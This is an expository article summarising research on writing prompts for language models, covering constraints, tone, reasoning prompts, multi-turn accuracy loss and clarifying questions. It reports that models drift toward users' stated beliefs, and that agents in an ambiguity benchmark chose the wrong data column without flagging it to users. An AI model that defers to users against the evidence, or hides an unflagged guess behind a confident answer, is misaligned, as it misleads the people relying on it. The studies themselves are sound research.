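The list of a function's inputs scored highest, at 2.45, because an agent could not easily guess the inputs and the list revealed nothing about the method. The long descriptions were nearly as necessary as names, but they scored −0.13 because they revealed about as much as they clarified.

Including the solution in a problem statement spoils a benchmark's measurement, but a user has no reason to keep the solution secret and may prefer a method that is known to work. Prescribing a method without checking it is risky because agents tend to follow such instructions and may overlook a better method. Hinting at the expected answer carries a related risk, which the next section covers.

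### Telling a useful constraint from a harmful one

A line in a problem statement is worth including if an answer that ignored it would be unacceptable and the model could not easily learn it elsewhere. Whether a line meets this test can depend on the task.

| Line in the prompt | What happens without it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Road lengths go up to 10⁹, for a Python program | Nothing, since Python handles large numbers | Leave it out |
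| The same limit, for a language with fixed-size numbers | Totals may overflow | Keep it |
| The name of a function that other software calls | The other software fails | Keep it |
| The command to use inside that function | Another command may work as well | Leave it out unless something depends on it |
| The full set of tests takes 20 minutes | The agent may run it repeatedly | Keep it in the standing file |
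| A tour of the project's folders | The agent finds the files about as quickly | Leave it out if other documentation exists |
| Last year's price list, next to this year's | Fewer chances to use the wrong price | Remove it, or say which list applies |

If the writer is still unsure about a line after the test, they can try deleting it, as with any other requirement. This takes several runs, because even meaningless text can change an answer. If the line limits the size of numbers, the runs should include an input close to that limit.

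## What wording, tone and prompting techniques change

Adding or deleting a line changes the content of a problem statement, while many popular tips, such as opening politely, giving the model a role or telling it to think harder, change only the wording. Rewording can affect which of the answers that fit the prompt the model gives and how often it makes mistakes, even though it doesn't change which answers fit.

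### Content and presentation in one experiment

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, varied both. They gave language models three tasks from experimental economics, where researchers use a codebook written for human annotators to sort the messages players send during a game. One task was to tell promises from empty talk. The other two were to judge how many steps of strategic thinking a message showed, on a scale from a specialised theory. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label two human annotators agreed on.

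The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy with a one-line description of the categories, with the codebook's full text, and with the full text plus the codebook's worked examples.

| Task | One line | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

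Definitions barely helped with promises, which are a familiar idea, but they added more than 30 points when the model had to learn the categories from the prompt.

Çelebi and Penczynski then kept the content fixed and tried four alternatives to the standard layout of headings and bullet points, including plain text. Across four models and three tasks, accuracy changed significantly in 12 of 48 comparisons with the one-line prompt and in 2 of 48 with the full text. No layout consistently raised or lowered accuracy. Translating a prompt without examples into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point.

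They suggest testing a prompt by reformatting and paraphrasing it, since a prompt that still gives the same results is probably well specified. The test can miss a gap in the prompt, because a model may fill it the same way whatever the wording. With the one-line prompt, 9 of GPT-5.4's 12 layout comparisons showed no significant change, although the model got about half the strategic-thinking messages wrong.

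### Why vague prompts are sensitive to format

Older research made format look much more important. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) lists studies, including one by Sclar and colleagues from 2023, in which changing the separator, spacing or capitalization changed results significantly. Pecher and colleagues suspected that many of these studies had used prompts with almost no instructions.

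One study compared ten minimal prompts with ten that named the task and the allowed answers. A minimal prompt might be a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:". On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 points across the prompts with instructions. Average accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so the instructions mainly made accuracy more consistent across prompts.

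The explanation lies in how the researchers choose the model's answer. They take the allowed label with the highest next-token probability. After "Sentiment:" alone, the text could continue in many ways, so every label gets a tiny probability. If "positive" gets 0.03% and "negative" 0.02%, an extra space could reverse the order. If the prompt names the two labels, they might get 90% and 8%, and the extra space would not reverse them. In the experiments, higher label probabilities went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.757.

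This suggests that underspecification caused much of the reported sensitivity to format, but it doesn't account for all of it. The prompts with instructions did worse than the minimal ones on a set of news articles, and other researchers have found large effects of format with well-specified prompts. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Adding two examples per label was the most consistent remedy, which fits the gains from examples in the codebook experiment.

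### Politeness, threats and flattery

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), the best-known study of tone, tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite openings to 84.8% with very rude ones.

The gap is two questions out of 50. If a change of tone flipped two answers at random, both would flip in the same direction half the time. The researchers ran each version ten times and found the gap statistically significant, but repeated runs show only that it holds for these 50 questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

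The gap nearly disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite openings and 82.6% with very rude ones. They also tried 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("I will destroy you"). The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Flattery | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
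|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10, while the scores of the two larger models hardly changed. Neutral wording scored within about two points of the best tone on every model, so it is a safe choice.

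Other studies also found little to gain from tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions from six subjects. Rudeness lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but the effects were mostly no longer statistically significant in the pooled results. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no way to predict which.

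### Step-by-step instructions and roles

Early results were better for asking a model to reason than for changing the tone of a prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that models solved more word problems when the prompt contained examples worked out in steps. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved many results without any examples. The intermediate results a model writes down can then guide its final answer.

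Many current models reason this way before answering, even when not told to. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) measured what prompting techniques add on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, using eight model set-ups that did not reason by default and four that did. The two columns come from different models, so only the differences within a column are meaningful.

| Prompt | Accuracy, no built-in reasoning | Accuracy, built-in reasoning |
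|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| "Step by step" | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| "Step by step", as an expert | 52.5% | 70.3% |
| Make a plan, then answer | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Question repeated | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| Write a background text, then answer | 47.2% | 67.9% |

Asking for reasoning added about four points for models that were not already reasoning, and the exact phrase made almost no difference. It added nothing measurable for models that were already reasoning. Switching on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold then added 0.5 to 2.1 points for the four model families tested.

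Comparisons like these are sensitive to how answers are scored. Another technique had the model write similar questions before answering, so its output contained several answers in the required format. Scoring the first answer instead of the last changed the technique's accuracy by more than 30 points, far more than any real difference in the table. The results also cover only multiple-choice questions.

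Reasoning doesn't make up for missing information either. In the codebook experiment, when the prompt had only the one-line description, high reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 points on the coordination games. Even on the coordination games, accuracy was 11.6 points higher with the full text and no reasoning than with the one-line description and high reasoning. With the full text in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

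The expert role in the table did slightly worse than the plain step-by-step instruction. Çelebi and Penczynski likewise found that a role such as "behavioral economist" never had a significant effect of its own when the prompt included the full codebook. But a sentence naming the kind of game raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about three points on two tasks. A role therefore probably helps when it carries a fact about the task. For example, "You are a Scottish solicitor" implies which law applies, though "Scots law governs this contract" is more explicit.

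### Repeating the prompt

Each token a language model reads can draw only on the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model can't use the question when it processes them. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) included the whole prompt twice, so that the second copy could draw on all of the first.

With reasoning switched off, repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 comparisons across seven models and significantly worse results in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. On an artificial task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the repetition itself caused the gain.

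When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and tied the rest. They note that reasoning models often begin by restating the request, which has a similar effect.

Preet and colleagues found no benefit from repetition, even when the models did not use reasoning. They tested different models, and the order of question and options may explain part of the conflict between the studies. Repetition is easy enough to try when a fast model without reasoning has to look something up in a long list.

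### Why techniques age

Techniques like these make up for a weakness in a particular generation of models, and they become unnecessary once developers train that weakness away. Step-by-step instructions are one example. Another is repeating instructions within a prompt, which Anthropic says its earlier models sometimes needed. The company has since deleted such repeats from Claude Code.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested whether prompting techniques lose their effect at the same rate across model families. They partly replicated an earlier study of Python functions from real projects, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. The table shows how much each technique changed the number of tasks solved compared with a plain request, averaged over three runs.

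| Model | Two examples | "Step by step" | Examples with right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10% | −1% | +8% |
| GPT-4o | +3% | −2% | +9% |
| Qwen2 7B | −6% | −3% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2% | −1% | +6% |
| Mistral 7B | +11% | +10% | +7% |
| Mistral Large | +12% | −4% | +12% |

Two examples helped GPT-4o less than they helped its predecessor, but they helped the newer Qwen model more than the older one. The researchers conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently across versions in each model family, and that users should not carry techniques over unchanged from one model to another.

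Each cell is weak evidence on its own. GPT-4o solved about 83 of the 195 tasks with a plain request, so a 3% gain is two or three more tasks. Mistral Large is much bigger than Mistral 7B, so differences between them could reflect size as well as age. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

In the table, the step-by-step instruction, which contains no information about the task, helped only Mistral 7B. Examples of inputs and correct outputs, which show what the function has to do, helped five of the six models. This suggests that information about a particular task stays useful longer than general advice.

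### Whether prompt engineering still matters

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, thinks that people overdo prompting. In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal (*Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, July 2026), he said that everyone is looking for "the one weird trick" and that it doesn't exist. He thinks the skill is to give the model a hard task and a way to verify its work. He also said that experienced engineers often fail by trying to make the model do the task exactly as they would.

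Cherny's example was a prompt to rewrite Claude's desktop app in another programming language, with instructions to run the old app, compare it with the new one pixel by pixel, and not stop until the rewrite was done.

The evidence on techniques supports Cherny's view of tricks, but the example is a poor argument against careful problem statements. The prompt was short but nearly complete, because the old app settled almost every question about how the new one should look and the comparison served as an acceptance test. Most requests come without a finished copy of the result. On the freelance jobs described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely delivered working software when it had only the client's first request. When a model struggles, Cherny himself advises prompting it better or giving it access to the missing context.

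*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) combined output formats, roles and urgent language in programming prompts. Constraints that were harmless or helpful alone could cause large losses in performance together, and testing each one separately could not show which models would do worse. Small models are also sensitive to tone, as the losses from threats and flattery show. A developer who sends thousands of requests to a small model therefore has reason to compare wordings, but someone with one question for a leading model has little.

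### Stated opinions

Wording that reveals the user's beliefs still strongly affects current models. Researchers call a model's tendency to defer to the user's view sycophancy. According to *AfriSyCo* (2026), early work showed that models trained on human preferences can move towards a user's stated belief even when this makes them less accurate.

Some movement can be reasonable, because an informed user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model's own knowledge makes A 80% likely. The user believes B, and users are right about such questions 70% of the time. If the two sources are independent, the odds in favour of A become

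(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7,

or a probability of about 63%. The model should become less sure but still answer A. Switching to B would make sense only if users were right more than 80% of the time. A model usually has no way of knowing how reliable a user is, and a confident tone is a poor guide.

*FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy in multi-turn conversations. It compared a baseline with a standing instruction to hold a position under pressure, draw proportionate conclusions and stay warm. The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic.

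| Model | Baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

These rates come from a test designed to detect the fault, so they probably overstate how often it occurs in ordinary use. A stricter, purely factual instruction lowered them by another 5 to 18 points. But with that instruction, the models failed 8% to 42% of separate checks on whether they gave users the acknowledgement they deserved.

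Users can write such an instruction themselves. One version, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), tells the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

### Leading questions and false premises

How firmly the user states an opinion also affects the answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of questions that end in "right?", cites earlier work in which sycophancy rose as the wording went from a question to a statement to a firm conviction. But it also cites an experiment in which models leaned towards "no" when researchers rephrased classification questions as statements to agree with.

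A false premise is harder to spot because the user doesn't present it as an opinion. A user who asks "Why does a slow yellow blink mean that my router is overheating?" is asking only for a reason. In the troubleshooting guide quoted earlier, that blink points to the Ethernet cable, so a correct answer has to reject the premise.

To ask neutrally, a user can leave out the conclusion and supply the observations behind it.

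| Leading wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| This contract looks fine, right? | List any terms in this contract that could cost me money. If there are none, say so. |
| The missing index is slowing this query down. How do I add one? | This query takes 40 seconds. What could be slowing it down, and how can I check each cause? |
| Why does a slow yellow blink mean that my router is overheating? | What does a slow yellow blink mean on this router? |
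| I really think we should move to Leeds. Do you agree? | Compare Leeds and York for a team of 12 that needs cheap office space. |

The contract request needs its second sentence because asking for faults is also leading, and a model may invent some to satisfy it.

A neutrally worded prompt should still include the user's requirements. "I think Leeds is cheaper" is a belief that the model should check, while "the office has to be in Leeds" is a constraint that it should follow. "I'd prefer Leeds" could be either, so the user should say which.

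When a decision matters, the user can ask the question twice in separate conversations, once from each side. If the model agrees with both sides, the wording probably decided the answer. Answers also vary between runs, so a single comparison proves little and each version is worth repeating a few times.

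## Giving the information at once or over a conversation

A user can put a complete problem statement in one message or supply its parts over several. By the last message the model has the same facts either way, but it often gives a worse answer when they arrived in pieces. Each time a chat model replies, its prompt is the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies and any guesses in them about facts it didn't have yet.

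### The same instructions, whole and in fragments

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using 600 complete instructions from established tests. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software functions, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. A model split each instruction into fragments, which the researchers then checked and edited. The first fragment gave the overall goal, and each of the others added one fact or condition.

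In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour and gains 12 overall, so he needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. The table splits the problem into fragments and gives the best answer possible after each one.

| Turn | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready? | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
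| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 in total | 3 hours |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

A model that answers at turn 4 will say three hours. One turn later it has to throw that result away.

GPT-4o mini played the user. At each turn it picked the fragment that best fitted the conversation, reworded it and sent it. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the fragments ran out. The model was not told that more information was coming. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten times on every instruction in three conditions: the original instruction, the fragments one per turn, and the fragments together as a bulleted list in one message. In total, they simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

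Performance fell by an average of 39% when the fragments arrived one per turn. The average loss per model ranged from 34% to 50%, and the strongest models lost about the same share as most of the weaker ones. The two models with built-in reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Models given the fragments together in a bulleted list kept 95.1% of their original performance. That figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers had discarded instructions that lost more than a fifth of their score in list form. It still shows that the fragments contained the necessary facts, so most of the 39% drop comes from spreading them over turns.

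### Less predictable more than less able

The researchers ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best run, and variation by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When models received the instructions in fragments, ability fell by 16% and variation rose by 112%. On average, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

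The distinction affects whether it is worth trying again after a conversation has failed. If a model's average falls from 90% to 60%, it might now always fail three of every ten tasks, all of which it used to solve, and trying those again would be pointless. Or it might solve nearly every task on some runs and fail the same task on others, so a fresh attempt has a good chance. The results were closer to the second pattern.

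With the complete instruction, lowering the temperature to zero cut the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. It hardly helped in conversations, because a small difference in an early reply can change every later one. A gap of about 30 points remained there even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

The number of pieces made little difference. When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, two were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini unreliable. The kind of task made more difference. In a translation test, each turn added two sentences of a German document, and GPT-4o scored 40.9 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 35.9 when it had the whole document at once. A new sentence hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones, whereas a new detail in a math problem, such as the snowballs melting, can change the whole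 answer.

### How conversations go wrong

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and identified four.

Models answered too early. On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the problems where a model waits may differ from those where it answers early. A training experiment described below gives better evidence that waiting helps.

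The models also relied on their earlier wrong answers. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the one before, and on three of the four tasks examined, even the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instructions. The final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer (850 characters versus 668), which suggests that the models kept code written for assumptions that no longer applied.

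The models gave less weight to facts from the middle of the conversation. This could be seen in the summarising task because each turn brought new documents and the summary had to cite its sources. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third turns.

On five of the six tasks, conversations in which the model gave the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. They did not control reply length to test this.

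### Repeating the facts

If scattered facts are the problem, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating them on the code, database, function-calling and arithmetic tasks. In one, the user ended the conversation by restating every fragment. In the other, each message repeated all the earlier fragments and added a new one.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
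|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All fragments as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One fragment per turn, then a recapitulation | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One new fragment per turn, with the earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One fragment per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |

A recap in the last turn recovered about half of GPT-4o's lost performance, while restatement at every turn recovered less than a fifth. The researchers call the recap unrealistic because a software system can't know which turn will be the last. A user often does know, and can send a recap then.

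The recap contains the same facts as the list in the second row and differs only in the conversation that came before it, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. Restating the facts in a new conversation therefore works better than restating them at the end of the old one.

Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, tried a more elaborate recapitulation that labels each past message with a score for its relevance to the goal. It did better than plain fragments in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, with gains of up to 37.7%. Some of that gain may come from the recapitulation rather than the labels. The models were from 2024 and 2025.

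### How far this holds for newer models

Newer models still do worse when they get the information over a conversation, but some lose less than GPT-4o. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a version of the same test on five models, using 627 instructions. When the facts were given in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, and the Chinese open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points on average over the same six tasks in the original study, so the size of the loss depends on the exact set-up, and Luna's loss is best compared with GPT-4o's 19.3.

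Splitting a question over several messages has a smaller effect on systems that look up documents before answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require combining several facts and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the expected answer, fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. Run-to-run variation rose by 47% when the system searched with all the messages.

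Google's Gemma-4-31B scored nearly as well with fragments (43.6) as with the complete question (44.3), but the variation between its runs nearly doubled with fragments because its best runs improved and its worst got worse. Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points with fragments.

When a system has to search for documents, a list of fragments can also be a poor search query. With a standard keyword search, the system found 45.6% of the documents it needed when it searched with the original question, but only 18.6% when it searched with the list. A final recap recovered nearly all the loss, or more, for three search methods that first use a model to pick out names or keywords. For the four that search with the text as written, it recovered between 7% and 39%. Even in conversations where the system found everything it needed under both conditions, answers scored 73.7 with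 the complete question and 62.1 with fragments.

### Training a model to wait

Developers can train much of the weakness away, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models learned from example conversations to wait, or ask for a missing detail, until they had enough information. In the second, one copy of each model saw the fragments as a single list, another saw them spread over a conversation, and training pushed the second copy's next-token probabilities towards the first's. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic problems.

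| Model | List in one message, before training | Fragments, before training | Fragments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of the accuracy they originally had with the list. The first stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, which supports the view that answering too early causes part of the loss. The models could already solve these problems when given a single message, and the second stage only taught them to do so in a conversation.

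Four remedies that needed no training, including a standing instruction to wait until all the information had arrived, made little difference or lowered accuracy. Users of small models therefore can't expect much from adding "don't answer yet" to a prompt. The study did not cover flagship models, which may follow such an instruction better. Training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with the list by 7.6 points.

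### Whether the model's own replies are to blame

Li and colleagues tested whether removing the model's side of the old conversation would reduce the harm it does. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, roughly a seventh of the average loss. Function-calling scores rose by 22.3 points, but code scores fell by 13.3, probably because earlier replies to a coding request contain useful drafts.

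On the tasks with right or wrong answers, blanking the replies corrected 50.9% of the failed conversations and caused 14.7% of the successful ones to fail. Some of the corrections may have come just from asking again, but in a small check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, blanking the replies did much better than regenerating the answer with them in place.

The researchers then took 237 conversations with clear losses and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one such change improved the result. Replies near the end were no more likely to be harmful than earlier ones, so users have no simple rule for which replies to distrust. According to Li and colleagues, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that a model's past replies can be unnecessary or harmful.

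### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these conversations used simulated users, who give one fact at a time, never change their minds, and eventually state every fact. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that models probably do worse in real conversations, since people also leave facts out, misunderstand terms and give up. Their test with two to eight fragments partly addresses the concern about realism, because the loss in performance did not depend on splitting the facts into tiny pieces.

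But real users can also do things that help. Someone who sees the answer "three hours" can reply that it ignores the melting, which is clearer than mentioning the melting as one more fact. In a first attempt to model a less tidy user, Chen and colleagues had the user state false values and correct them later. Their trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate with this user as with a cooperative one. It is still unclear how much accuracy real people lose by giving the information over a conversation.

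Results from conversations between real people are mixed. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected threads from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients' questions. They asked five models the patients' questions in order and had GPT-4o grade the answers against the physicians'. All five models scored lower on the third question than on the first. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 72.3 to 47.3.

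Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' own. This should have helped if the models' earlier mistakes were lowering their scores, but GPT-5 fell further, to 50.0, and two other models also did worse. Haiku gained only 3.6 points. The researchers conclude that models do worse on follow-up questions mostly because the questions themselves are harder. Follow-up questions may also be harder to grade, since an answer had to match what one physician chose to say at that point in the exchange.

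The study does not contradict the simulations, because it never compares a conversation with a single message containing the same facts. It does show that a decline over a real conversation is not enough to conclude that the conversation caused it. The simulated experiments are artificial, but they hold the task fixed, so they are better evidence on whether giving the information gradually affects the answers. They are weaker evidence on how much it matters in everyday use.

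### Continuing or starting again

When the user knows all the requirements, it is better to give them in one message. Often, though, the user learns what they want only by seeing a first attempt, or the model has to ask about something the user forgot. A conversation is then a good way to collect the requirements, but not to produce the final answer. For example, the agents delivered fewer of the freelance software jobs described earlier when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code.

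Continuing a conversation makes sense when the answer so far is right and the next message only builds on it, such as the next paragraph to translate or a request to shorten a summary. A request that makes sense without the earlier messages can go in a new conversation, where they can't interfere. Restarting is worthwhile when a new fact changes the whole answer, or when the model has built on a wrong assumption and corrections keep producing longer answers that repeat the mistake.

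Laban and colleagues suggest that users who want to try again first ask the model to gather everything they have said into one statement, which they can paste into a new conversation. The statement should read as a full request rather than a list of fragments, particularly if the system will search for documents. Users should also include anything worth keeping from earlier replies, such as a working program, because removing the model's earlier replies hurt performance on coding tasks.

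The user needs to check the consolidated statement first, because it was written by the same model that lost track of the conversation. Suppose someone asked for a week in Lisbon and the model assumed a small budget. The summary may list "budget hotels" as a requirement and omit the wheelchair access mentioned in the third message. The user should delete anything they didn't ask for and look especially for missing facts from the middle of the conversation. If restarting isn't practical, sending the corrected statement as the next message should still recover part of the loss.

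## Getting the model to ask for what is missing

When a request leaves something open, a model can ask a clarifying question, look for the answer in the files it has, or pick a default and say which one it picked. All three require the model to detect the gap, which models often fail to do.

### Noticing the gap

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports from Python software. They used GPT-4o to remove most of the detail from each report, then gave the agents a mixture of shortened and full reports. An agent that could tell the two apart would ask questions only about the shortened ones. The instructions ranged from a neutral version, which said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, to the strongest, which said asking was critical to success.

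| Model | Neutral: silent on a shortened report | Neutral: asked about a full report | Strong: silent on a shortened report | Strong: asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

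With stronger instructions to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 got better both at asking about incomplete reports and at not asking about complete ones. Llama began to ask about almost everything, DeepSeek asked less, and Qwen never asked. For most of these models, the stronger instructions changed how often they asked but didn't make them better at telling an incomplete report from a complete one. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would be counted as not asking.

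Newer agents also fail to notice missing information, in data analysis as well as in code. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) hid which column of the data the agent should predict in 51 prediction tasks. One task originally asked the agent to predict the number of bicycles rented. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible second column called "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value". Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks.

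The error rate is unsurprising, since an agent that guessed between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time. More worryingly, the agents flagged the choice in their final answers in at most 4% of runs. Their programs ran and produced well-formed predictions, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

Agents recovered most of the score they lost to ambiguity when the researchers let them ask one question of under 50 words before starting. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the clear tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, and 0.52 on the ambiguous ones when it could ask a question. A model answered the questions, and unlike real colleagues, it was always available and truthful.

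The wording of the instruction again made a large difference. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions about 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But on a second set of 61 tasks, where the missing fact was how the predictions would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked when given the same instruction. A more encouraging instruction led to more of the right questions but also many needless ones. On clear tasks in the first set, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style preferences. No combination of model and instruction worked well on both sets.

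### Asking useful questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents choose their questions. They built 300 tasks, half database queries and half software changes, and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing facts, such as how long a "quick pit stop" lasts, and others were vague or contradictory requirements. A model played the human expert and answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. The table shows the results on database queries. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

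| Model | Gaps resolved | Questions that hit a gap | Tasks passed with all the facts | Tasks passed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

On the software tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2% of the gaps or passed more than 9.4% of the tasks. The drop in performance is larger than users would see in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. Gemini resolved nearly as many gaps as Claude but wasted more questions, while the two GPT models asked reasonable questions but far too few.

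Models also stop asking questions too soon. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and let six models ask one question at a time. The problems needed about 1.65 questions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 with its reasoning switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were unrelated to the deleted details.

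When a problem had one gap, the best model asked about it 30% of the time, and when a problem had two, the best model asked about both 8% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that models struggle when several gaps occur together. But the drop could just as well occur if each gap were no harder to find than a gap on its own. Gemini found a single gap 27% of the time, and if it found each of two gaps independently at that rate, it would find both about 7% of the time (0.27²).

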